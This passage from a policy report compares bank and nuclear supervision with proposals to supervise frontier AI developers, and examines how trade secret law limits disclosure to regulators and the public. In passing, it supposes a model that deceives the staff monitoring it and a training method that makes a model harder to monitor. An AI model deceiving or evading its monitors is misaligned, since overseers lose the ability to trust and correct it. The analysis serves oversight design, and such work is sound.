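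An examiner who finds a serious fault can issue a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. These findings go confidentially to the bank's managers and board, and explain what is wrong and what would be satisfactory. For more serious faults, supervisors can also lower the bank's rating or take formal enforcement action. At the end of 2025 the eight largest groups had 121 open findings, an average of about 15 each.

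The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) traces the power to issue written findings to the two agencies' long-standing right to inspect banks. (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, oversees national banks, and the FDIC insures deposits.) Among the cases the rule cites is *Gaubert*, in which the Supreme Court tolerated advice much more intrusive than a written finding. Officials who issue a finding shape part of the bank's plan, but they usually leave the bank some choice about how to fix the problem.

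### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations two inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the plant must give them a rent-free private office if the agency asks for one. The same regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, gives them "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have identified themselves and complied with the site's security and radiation rules.

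According to the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), inspectors look for objective evidence that a plant is operating safely and try to identify the causes of any decline before it creates an undue risk. They watch staff at work and check equipment, giving priority to what matters most to safety. Every plant gets a minimum level of inspection, and plants with worse results get more.

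A separate chapter of the NRC's manual, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, limits what inspectors may do with their access. They should keep to the agency's official positions, avoid personal interpretations, and not voice any opinion that they could run the reactor better. They may not compile trends from minor problems. They have to discuss their findings with a manager before presenting them to the company, and managers oversee decisions about how serious a finding is and whether to punish the plant.

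The company remains responsible for safety and must correct every breach of the rules, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (March 2026), which explains a large cut in inspections. Together with changes from 2025 and others the NRC had proposed for security, the cut reduces routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC justified it with 25 years of records showing that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little. Resident inspectors kept eight inspection procedures and lost five, whose most important parts moved into others, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

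An inspection that rarely finds anything may be unnecessary, or it may be the reason operators behave well, and records of past findings cannot fully show which is true. Anyone supervising AI developers would start without even those records.

### Seeing without acting: Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as technology companies deposited money, most of it above the deposit insurance limit. The bank invested much of the money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Californian officials closed the bank on 10 March.

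Its supervisors had seen the problems. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. In November 2021 examiners issued six findings about its ability to meet withdrawals, and in May 2022 they told it that its risk management programme was "not effective". Yet in August 2022 they still rated its liquidity, meaning its access to cash, as satisfactory. The bank had also broken its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners began advising it about weaknesses in this area in 2020, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022.

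The bank's managers did not treat these warnings as urgent. When the bank breached an interest rate limit in April 2022, they changed their assumptions about how long deposits would stay, which did not reduce the risk. Supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to improvements, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

The Federal Reserve blamed the delay partly on how its staff made decisions. Regional supervisors had the authority to change the bank's ratings, but they usually sought agreement from staff in Washington first, and kept gathering evidence while the bank got worse. The bank's good ratings from when it was smaller also made staff hesitate. In November 2021 they wondered whether they could reasonably downgrade a bank they had rated satisfactory in July.

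Policy contributed too, because a 2018 law and the rules that followed it delayed stricter standards for banks of this size. As a result, the bank would not have faced its first official stress test until 2024. Staff told reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required this. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement about the bank's information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

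The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, disputes part of this account. Its *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* attributes more of the failure to inflation and the central bank's own interest rate rises than to the 2018 law. The Federal Reserve concedes that blame is difficult to apportion after a single failure. The Federal Reserve's account of its staff's delays is easier to trust, since it rests on staff records and interviews and makes the institution look bad.

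Adding staff did not solve the problem in time. The bank's supervisory team grew from about eight people to 20 in March 2021, but the new team needed many months to make its first assessments. By 2022 officials had enough information to justify stronger action, and more reports would probably have led only to more discussion.

### Complaints that examiners do too much

Many banks have the opposite complaint, that examiners interfere with lawful business. A bank that wants a good rating has a strong reason to accept an examiner's suggestion, so officials can change its behaviour without writing a rule or defending one in court. Commenters on the OCC and FDIC's proposal wrote that examiners' demands took up more and more of employees' time, and that findings had moved decisions from public rulemaking to private supervision. One commenter thought limiting examiners' discretion would help prevent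 "debanking", in which banks drop lawful customers. The gun group made similar allegations against New York's regulator in *Vullo*. Banks have an interest in lighter supervision, though, and outsiders can rarely check such complaints because examination records are secret.

American regulators have largely accepted the criticism. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) published new principles telling its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, by its two senior supervision officials, Guynn and Williams (2026), lets examiners issue a finding about a bank's safety only if the fault has caused significant financial harm or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if left alone. Examiners should normally rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a fault. They can still mention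 smaller weaknesses, but only as non-binding observations.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing all its open findings about banks' safety, closing or downgrading those that did not fit its supervisory operating principles. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine judged that the principles on balance favour the supervised banks (*Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles*, 2026).

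The OCC and FDIC adopted a similar standard as a binding rule in August, and it has applied since 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has comparable standards in its guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Under the rule, examiners may issue a finding only if the bank has broken a banking law, or if its imprudent conduct has caused material financial harm, could reasonably be expected to cause it, or threatens the deposit insurance fund. They must explain the basis for each finding to the bank. A risk to the bank's reputation that is unrelated to its finances is not grounds for a finding, according to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026).

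Supporters think this will restrain examiners while still letting them spot problems. In *Bank Supervision*, the American Action Forum welcomes the limits on informal findings but warns that their success will depend on how the agencies carry them out.

Defenders of discretion replied that the limits would stop examiners from acting early. Some commenters argued that poor procedures and paperwork are often the first sign of financial trouble. Others feared that banks would improve their short-term results at the expense of their controls. One recalled that before the 2008 financial crisis, regulations could not keep up with banks' new products. The agencies answered that their experience did not support the argument about procedures and paperwork. They also said the new standard would have allowed a finding against Silicon Valley Bank, since a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable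 throughout 2022.

The agencies are probably right about the wording, but their answer doesn't address the defenders' point. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners could already have issued a finding under the looser old standard, and they waited. A higher standard gives a cautious examiner another reason to wait. The new principles also rely more on non-binding observations, the same kind of advice the bank had received about interest rates. On the other hand, a bank with 31 findings may treat them all as paperwork, as Silicon Valley Bank's board often did. Fewer, more serious findings could be harder to ignore if officials followed them up.

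One of the Federal Reserve's changes would suit AI well. If a bank finds a fault itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners will normally record an observation instead of a finding. This gives companies a reason to look for their own faults and admit them. Companies could also get a serious problem treated lightly by reporting it first, so supervisors would need to check that the fix worked.

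### The proposal to supervise AI developers

No such system exists for AI yet, but supporters have worked out how one might operate. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law forbidding companies to train models above a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports on the company's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more information, read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and observe meetings.

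Wills would combine these powers with discretion over how to respond. At first, supervisors could mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a company's licence. He thinks this suits a technology whose worst risks are still speculative, because the government can build expertise without setting rigid rules too soon. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, he would regulate the company itself, so supervisors could also learn how staff use unreleased models.

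Under the ban on unsupervised training, a supervised developer could start training runs without getting each one approved. If it decided in January to start a large run in April, the supervisors would probably have seen the budget in December and could ask about security before anyone had bought the extra equipment. If nothing worried them, the run would go ahead. The law would still need to limit the grounds on which supervisors could use their strongest powers.

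| | Large banks | Nuclear plants | Wills's proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials can see | Internal reports, records and managers | The site, on the same terms as employees | Internal documents, meetings and staff at all levels |
| What they can require | Correction of a written finding | Correction of any breach of the rules | Changes or delays, and in extreme cases loss of the licence |
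| What stays with the firm | Lending, investment and other daily decisions | Running the reactor | What to build and how, unless supervisors see a serious risk |

Wills acknowledges that supervisors might act arbitrarily, defer too much to the industry, or leave companies unsure how to comply. The records supervisors hold could attract hackers, and their remit could gradually spread to issues that other regulators handle better. In his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could work.

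Some supporters of supervision would go further and assign each developer a permanent team of officials in constant contact with it. A company can learn to satisfy a standard form, but it is harder to prepare for questions from people who know its staff and its past answers. Complex organisations take time to understand, so officials who moved from firm to firm would keep starting again. Danger can also grow quickly between scheduled inspections, particularly when staff are using an unreleased model to build the next one.

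Such a team could receive automatic summaries from the company's own monitoring of its models, talk to safety staff every week, and occasionally investigate one subject thoroughly, for instance by repeating a surprising safety test. Its members would not necessarily need desks in the company's offices, because most of the evidence about an AI model is on computers, whereas a nuclear inspector has to see pumps and valves. British bank regulators generally do not keep staff permanently at banks, although the OCC does. Supervisors who needed to examine a model's internal workings could do so on the company's premises, so that no copy of its weights left the building.

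Supervisors could ignore some material altogether, such as training algorithms. These are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and supervisors would rarely need them to judge whether its safety tests were adequate.

Even a permanent team would depend on the company to sort and explain most of its records, and could not stop two executives from having a private conversation. But it would have a legal right to the access that third-party assessors currently negotiate. Companies would also have some reason to be open, because hiding something might lead to a much closer investigation.

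### How far the comparison holds

The best argument for copying the banking model is that there are few developers. Assigning a team of 20 to each of five companies would take 100 people. If each person cost $400,000 a year including overheads, the teams would cost $40 million a year, a fraction of the cost of developing a single leading model. The government could recover this through fees on the companies.

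AI supervisors would need to work faster than Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who spent seven months preparing one agreement. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so an AI supervisor working at the bank supervisors' pace would be writing about models the company had already replaced. Supervisors would need authority to issue urgent findings within days, without agreement from several layers of management, and companies would need a quick way to contest them. Those arrangements matter at least as much as the size of the supervisory team.

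Long introductory periods would cause the same problem. Under the rules, Silicon Valley Bank had more than two years between crossing a size threshold and its first official stress test. An AI developer could go through several generations of models in that time.

Supervisors of AI also lack agreed measures of risk. Bank examiners can check whether a loss would leave a bank without enough capital, and nuclear inspectors can use estimates of how likely each component is to contribute to an accident. METR could estimate only roughly how much progress at Anthropic had sped up, and estimating the chance of a catastrophe is harder.

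Agreed measures can also mislead. One common indicator compared a bank's stable deposits with its total assets, and it made Silicon Valley Bank look safe because the formula counted the bank's large uninsured deposits as stable. Good supervisors would have noticed that most of these depositors came from one industry and might all withdraw their money at the same time. This is a reason to give supervisors discretion even in an industry with decades of data.

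The Federal Reserve's new standard would work badly if a legislature copied it for AI. In the earlier high-stakes example (1,000 units of harm against a cost of 8), intervening is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds 0.8%, but few people would call even 1% "a significant probability". Supervisors who saw a 1% chance of harm would have to let the model go ahead or exaggerate the risk. A better standard for AI would let them act on a smaller chance when the possible harm was larger. The OCC and FDIC already do something a little like this by accepting a lower threshold of harm at riskier banks.

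Nuclear inspection depends on detailed rules that tell inspectors what a safe plant looks like. For AI, protection against theft comes closest to having such rules. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical sites. One of its models for AI would require the developers of high-risk systems to meet government security standards. Officials would inspect the companies in person, receive quarterly risk reports and test security by trying to break into company systems. They could suspend a company's operations if it failed to comply. Mitch and colleagues expect this model to achieve the most security and burden companies the most.

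Inspectors working to a written standard would need less discretion than Wills's supervisors. That suggests using nuclear-style inspection for security and bank-style examination for questions such as whether the company tested its model properly. By Wills's condition, supervisors should not have broad discretion over the security of model weights if a fixed standard would be enough.

Pay is likely to be the hardest difference to overcome. Wills points out that AI companies can pay much more than the government, though he thinks some people would accept less for the chance to influence important decisions. Bank examiners also earn less than many of the people they examine, but they can learn established methods from colleagues. An AI supervisor would have to judge methods that a few hundred people at the companies had just invented.

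### Capture

Regulators become captured when they start to favour the firms they oversee over the public. Money can cause this, for example if an examiner hopes for a well-paid job at the bank. Familiarity can too, when officials who spend every day with a firm's staff come to see problems as the staff do. Supervision is particularly vulnerable because officials have discretion, work closely with the firm and keep most of what they learn secret. The same conditions could make an official unfairly hostile. The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards the company.

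Supervisors can fail without any sign of corruption. The Federal Reserve found no evidence that Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had behaved unethically. Some of the pressure to be lenient came from the top of the agency, so moving examiners to another bank would not have removed it. Remedies that focus on junior staff can therefore miss part of the problem.

Rotation prevents officials from spending their whole career with one company. The NRC (2013) limited resident inspectors' tours to seven years, but the March 2025 edition of the same chapter no longer contains the limit (it may have moved to another document). The agency still requires inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and managers to assess the inspectors' objectivity annually. Seven years at one AI company would be very long. Moving officials every two or three years might be a reasonable compromise,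 especially if only part of each team moved at once, since replacing the whole team would lose the knowledge that made it useful.

A cooling-off period bars officials from taking a job with a company they supervised until some time after they leave the agency. This removes one temptation to favor the company but makes recruitment harder. Suppose an engineer could earn $1 million a year at a developer and earns $200,000 at the agency. A two-year ban could cost them another $1.6 million if nobody else offered more than the agency did, and their technical knowledge would be out of date by the end. A shorter ban, limited to the companies the person had supervised, would deter fewer applicants. The agency could also pay more.

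Fees on the companies could fund higher salaries without general taxation. But they would make the supervisor dependent on the companies if a company could refuse to pay or choose a cheaper supervisor, as evaluators might fear under Anthropic's draft bill. A legislature could avoid this by fixing the fee in law and giving companies no choice of supervisor, though the industry could still lobby the legislature to reduce the fee.

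Comparing companies can expose a lenient supervisory team. If one team accepted a safety test that four others had rejected, its managers would have a reason to ask why. Bank regulators call such comparisons horizontal reviews. Since late 2025 the Federal Reserve has cut them back for large banks, and it now holds them only when a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs. It also told examiners not to criticise a bank merely for falling short of its peers' best practice. That is fair to the banks, but an AI supervisor without agreed standards would need comparisons more than a bank supervisor does.

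People outside the agency also need to check the supervisors. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve's inspector general conducted a separate investigation. The resulting *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended, among other things, guidance on weighing future risks as well as current financial results. Such a review would be more useful before a disaster. Once a year, an inspector with access to confidential records could review every developer's open findings, note how long each had gone unresolved, and ask the supervisors what they planned to do about the oldest.

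## How trade secret law limits disclosure to regulators and the public

American trade secret law mainly limits what officials can do with a company's secrets after they see them, especially whether they can publish them. It does not stop a legislature from letting supervisors read any document in a company, including those that contain some of its most valuable secrets.

### What counts as a trade secret

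Federal law defines trade secrets broadly. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), any financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information can be one, including "plans" and "methods". The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. Proper means include reverse engineering, which is studying a product to work out how to make it, and independently having the same idea.

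A trade secret can therefore be quite ordinary information. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, gives the example of knowing what does not work, and argues that even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular ability could qualify. Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that companies find it easier to protect specific details than general descriptions because details help competitors copy what a company does. The table applies the definition to five things a regulator might ask about.

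| Item | Is it likely to be a trade secret? | What would end the secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Yes, if the description would help a rival copy it. "We filter our data" would not | Publication, or rivals working it out for themselves |
| Computing budget | Yes for exact figures and how the company divides them, less clearly for a rough total that outsiders can estimate | Disclosure to investors, for example |
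| Release date | Yes, if rivals could profit from knowing it | The announcement |
| Evaluation results | Often before release, but rarely for a test that anyone can run on a public model | Release, unless the test itself is secret |
| Weakness in a safeguard | Doubtful | Repair, or discovery by outsiders |

Most secrets about plans lose their value over time. A release date may be worth a lot to a rival in March and nothing after the launch in June. A law could therefore keep a report confidential at first and require its publication later.

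A weakness in a safeguard fits the definition of a trade secret poorly. A rival might profit from knowing about it by advertising its own model as safer, but an attacker is the most likely to use it. The company has a good reason to keep the weakness secret, but that reason has little to do with competition.

### Commerce, security and embarrassment

A company may want to hide a fact because a rival or an attacker could use it, or because it makes the company look bad. Trade secret law addresses use by rivals. California's SB 53 lists cybersecurity, public safety and national security as separate reasons for removing information from a published document, but does not list embarrassment.

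A fact can move between these categories over time. During the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons, publishing the gap could have helped a malicious contractor. Once Anthropic had closed it, an attacker could not have used the information, and a rival would have learned little from it about building models. A company that still wanted to hide such a gap would mostly be protecting its reputation.

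A single document can also contain all three kinds of information. Suppose a company tests whether its model can help someone make a weapon, and the model does well. The model's answers are dangerous, the testing method may be commercially valuable, and the overall result is embarrassing. Only a few cleared people should see the answers. Officials who cannot pass the method to rivals could safely read it, and the public could be told the result without seeing the answers or the method. If the company labels the whole document a trade secret, it also hides the result from the public.

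### Whether telling a regulator destroys the secret

Companies can argue that a duty to report destroys their trade secrets. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a dispute about pesticide data, that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation to protect it loses the property right. On this argument, agency staff are such people, so a developer that describes its training method to an agency loses its right to the secret.

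The argument fails if officials must keep the information secret. Texas requires tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, but bars officials from publishing lists that are trade secrets. According to the federal appeals court decision in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (First Circuit, 2002), the companies complied with the Texas law and never challenged it. They sued over a similar requirement in Massachusetts, where officials could publish the lists.

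The Trade Secrets Act, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets and many other business details that they learn in their work, unless the law authorises it. An official who does so faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be removed from their job. The Act also covers some outsiders, including company employees on assignment to a federal agency, so it could apply to engineers whom an AI office borrowed from industry.

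The public can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For decades, courts treated information as "confidential" only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get information in future, according to Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*. The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019, in a case about a newspaper's request for the amounts individual grocery shops received in food stamps. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, according to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

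A developer's confidential report about its next training run should pass this test easily, and an embarrassing report probably would too. The majority did not require genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. Justice Breyer, writing for three justices who disagreed with part of the ruling, wanted to require it and thought that embarrassment should not be enough. As a result, commercial and embarrassing information, which SB 53 distinguishes, can get the same protection once a document reaches a federal agency.

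The Court did not decide whether private information stays confidential if the government gives no assurance that it will keep it private. A legislature could avoid the question by writing that assurance into an AI reporting law. The exemption permits an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to, so a company that wants certainty that its records won't be released needs a separate rule forbidding officials to release them.

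### Where the protection is weak

The Trade Secrets Act protects companies less than its penalties suggest. The U.S. Supreme Court called it "not a guarantee of confidentiality", because it punishes only unauthorised disclosure and Congress can authorise more disclosure. It does not generally cover state officials, so protection for reports filed with California or New York depends on state law. Prosecutions are also rare. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page of federal enforcement data, lists two in fiscal year 2026. Officials may seldom leak, or prosecutors may seldom catch those who do.

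It is doubtful whether the Act covers a former official who discloses secrets after taking a job with a rival, because it applies to a person "being an officer or employee". Trade secret law may still apply, since disclosing a secret that one had a duty to keep counts as misappropriation. Even memorised facts can be trade secrets, according to *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California.

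But a company would have to show that the rival had knowingly obtained or used the information. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed a suit against OpenAI by Elon Musk's company xAI, involving former xAI employees, because xAI's amended complaint still did not plausibly allege that OpenAI had done either (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). A developer that suspected a former inspector of sharing its secrets with a rival would have the same difficulty. A cooling-off period before the inspector could join a rival would help more than a lawsuit, because nobody would have to prove what the inspector said.

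A duty of confidentiality does not stop hackers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of five developers has a 2% chance every year of losing its plans to thieves, so that thieves obtain an average of 0.1 sets of plans a year. If an agency holds copies of all five sets and is as well protected as the companies, it adds another 0.1 (5 × 2%) and doubles the total. A badly protected agency would add more. If the agency instead stores only dates, sizes and conclusions, and reads training methods on the company's own computers, a break-in at the agency exposes only the least valuable material.

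The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets the state's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services send reports of critical safety incidents, and reports from whistleblowers, to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The two offices must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but the law does not require the recipients to protect what they receive. Federal law decides who can see any copies sent to the federal government. The clause on sharing does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use, so these appear to stay with the Office of Emergency Services.

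Removing developers' names may not do much to hide their identities when there are so few of them. If California's annual report described an incident in which a model deceived the staff monitoring it, journalists would have only a handful of companies to ask.

### When publication takes a company's property

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. The Supreme Court decided in *Monsanto* that this rule covers trade secrets. The outcome depended mostly on what protections the law guaranteed when the company submitted its data.

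Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it needed to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The U.S. Supreme Court held that whether disclosing the data could be a taking of Monsanto's property depended on when the company had submitted it. Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not address disclosure, and Monsanto could not reasonably have expected secrecy in an industry that had long been a matter of public concern. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law let companies mark their data as trade secrets and explicitly guaranteed protection for them, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. After that, an amended law allowed the agency to disclose most safety data, and companies that still applied knew the terms.

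In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, the Supreme Court overturned a lower court's order that had blocked the disclosure rules, because Monsanto could claim compensation from the government afterwards. Hattingh's 2025 article incorrectly describes the Court as striking down part of the law. Under a federal AI law, the government might likewise have to compensate a developer for disclosing its trade secrets, but the developer might not be able to stop the disclosure.

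The agency could take Monsanto's property by using the company's protected data to assess a rival's pesticide, just as it could by publishing the data. AI supervisors might do something similar if they learned a safety technique from one developer and taught it to the others, as Wills would like them to. A legislature that wants supervisors to do this should say so before companies hand anything over.

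*Reilly* shows that a company may win even if no official has promised it secrecy. A 1996 Massachusetts law let the state publish a tobacco brand's list of ingredients if there was a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that this "could reduce risks to public health". Tobacco companies sued before submitting anything. Nobody disputed that the lists were trade secrets or that publication would make it much easier to copy the brands, some of which were worth billions of dollars.

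Two of the three judges who heard the case ruled for the companies, for different reasons. Judge Torruella found that "could" was too weak a standard for destroying such valuable property, and that the state had not shown why it needed full publication. Texas collected the lists in confidence, and Minnesota published only whether products contained certain hazardous ingredients. He also noted that Monsanto had received a registration and a period of exclusive use in return for its data, whereas Massachusetts offered only the right to sell a legal product.

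The decision does not bind courts in California or New York, and its split reasoning makes it a weaker guide than *Monsanto*. Still, both cases suggest that a legislature should state in advance what officials may publish, tie publication to a specific danger, and have officials publish a warning instead of the secret itself where a warning would be enough. Under Torruella's reasoning, a state that licenses developers might have more freedom to publish their secrets than one that only demands reports, because a licence gives the company something in return.

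xAI is challenging a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law covers models released since January 2022 and has no exemption for trade secrets. In January 2026 xAI asked a federal court to suspend it, arguing that it would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The judge refused in March, but he wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he found only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for an emergency order, and did not approve the law.

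California told the Ninth Circuit that its AI disclosure law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Weld 2026, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

xAI's weakest point seems to be the level of detail. A summary can say that the company filters its data without explaining how, and Hattingh notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published theirs. Its complaint about models released before the law existed is stronger, since a company cannot now choose to have kept an old model off the market.

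### Secrecy clauses in AI laws

SB 53 allows a developer to redact only what is necessary for a reason the law permits. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away. It must also keep the full text for five years.

The right to redact covers only published documents, not the confidential summaries that companies send to the Office of Emergency Services. But companies write these summaries themselves, so they can leave out a secret without saying so. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries.

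The California Legislature justified exempting these summaries, along with incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, from the state's public records law by saying that publishing them could threaten public safety or disrupt the response to an incident. Although that reason concerns security, the exemption covers each report in full, including anything merely embarrassing.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and show officials the unredacted one on request, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). If the amended Act drops officials' right to see the full protocol, New York will lose its better check on redactions.

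The EU's AI Act relies more on confidential access than on redaction. Article 78 requires the European Commission and national authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect any trade secrets they obtain, secure the data against hackers, and delete the data when they no longer need them. Early deletion would reduce the harm from a leak, but it could remove old forecasts that officials need to judge a company's new ones. To keep those forecasts, officials would have to treat that comparison as one of the purposes for which they collected the data.

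Executive Order 14409 gives developers the least legal protection. Companies that let the government test their models would do so under "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. But according to the Federal Register text, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer would need a separate agreement that sets out its protection. The framework may contain standard terms, but it is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether they are strong.

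### Whether redaction could defeat the laws

In a 2025 Lawfare article, Hattingh argues that the right to redact could defeat the purpose of draft bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois in two ways. First, a company might lawfully redact a real trade secret that the public needs in order to judge the danger, such as the whole description of an efficient new safety test that rivals could copy if they knew the basic idea. Second, it might redact something that only arguably qualifies as a trade secret, because there is no procedure for challenging the claim.

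He adds that the bills could make stricter laws harder to pass later. Companies that have always been free to redact may come to expect that freedom, and reasonable expectations carry weight under *Monsanto*. A state could still change the rules for future documents, as Congress did in 1978, but it might have to pay if it published earlier ones it had promised to protect.

Hattingh proposed that companies should not be able to withhold a trade secret if the public needs it in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. Companies could still redact for other reasons, such as security. He also wanted companies to submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge the redactions after hearing the company's side. A federal chemical statute cited by the First Circuit already has a similar rule, under which the EPA discloses confidential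 business information if this is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

Defenders of SB 53 reply that a developer has to justify each redaction in public, and that the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could apply if its justification is false. Excessive redaction would also look bad, and ZwillGen, a law firm, warns developers that it may make their disclosures less effective. Defenders also argue that the exemption helps protect the law from legal challenges. Hattingh accepts that SB 53 and the RAISE Act are safer from a challenge like xAI's, partly because they exempt trade secrets and partly because they concern mass deaths and billion-dollar damage.

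The legal reply is the strongest, because a court that struck down SB 53 would leave the public with less than a partly redacted framework. But the replies about false justifications depend on someone checking whether the justifications are true, and SB 53 gives the attorney general no routine right to see the full text. The attorney general would normally have to suspect a violation before investigating, with little evidence beyond the redacted version. METR's readers cannot check the pages that Anthropic removed either, although METR saw the originals.

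California could fix this with little legal risk by requiring developers to file the full document confidentially alongside the published one. That would reveal nothing to rivals, so a takings claim would be weak. Hattingh's public-interest exception carries more legal risk because it would force publication. It is narrower than the Massachusetts law because it would cover only information the public needs, but it would still offer companies nothing in return. Confidential filing would solve much of the problem even if a court rejected the exception.

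### One training run, three descriptions

Suppose a developer decides in January to start a training run on 1 April that will use 10²⁷ operations, five times as many as its last run. It has a new reinforcement learning method that it believes no rival has found. Its staff have also found a flaw in the system that controls access to the model's weights, and expect to fix it by 15 March. The company could describe this plan at three levels of detail.

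| | Regulator, in a confidential filing | Assessor, on the company's computers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Start on 1 April, end in August, release in November | The dates for its own tests | A new model this year |
| Size | 10²⁷ operations | The same figure, with the bookings behind it | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Method | The company has a new method, which may make the model harder to monitor | Enough detail to test the monitoring | Pretraining, then reinforcement learning |
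| Expected abilities | The model may cross the company's threshold for hacking | The forecast and its data | The company is preparing stronger safeguards against hacking |
| Security | A serious flaw in access controls, repair due by 15 March | The flaw and the repair | The run will not start until an assessor has confirmed the security |
| Outside testing | Four weeks in September, with the testers' names | The full test plan | Four weeks of outside testing before release |

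The assessor sees more technical detail than the regulator but less of the company's schedule. The regulator needs the whole plan to decide whether to object, but it can rely on the assessor's conclusion about the flaw, so it doesn't have to store instructions for exploiting it. A thief who broke into the agency in February would learn that the flaw existed, which would still be harmful, but not where to find it.

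An official who holds the confidential version can also check the public one against it. If the repair slipped to May and the run began in April anyway, the official would know, without publishing anything about the flaw, that the company's security promise had turned out false. The public would not know until someone acted, so the law should require the company to correct its statement.

The new method is the hardest item to classify. Under SB 53, the company could probably redact it from a published document as a trade secret. Under Hattingh's exception, it would have to disclose that the model may be harder to monitor, if people needed to know that to understand the danger, but it could keep the details of the method secret. A warning that monitoring may get worse is useful to the public and gives rivals only a faint clue, although a company might claim both the warning and the details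 as trade secrets.

After the November release, the dates and the size of the run would have lost most of their commercial value. The regulator could then publish its version, leaving out the method and any unfixed flaws. To avoid the risk of a taking under *Monsanto*, the legislature would have to announce this rule before the company filed its report in January.

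## How disclosure affects competition between developers

When a regulator publishes a developer's training dates, the developer's rivals can read them too. Competition lawyers worry that companies that know each other's plans will compete less. Many people who work on AI safety worry that a company will instead rush when it learns what a rival is about to do. Either could happen, depending on which plans become known and to whom.

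### Why plans are more sensitive than past facts

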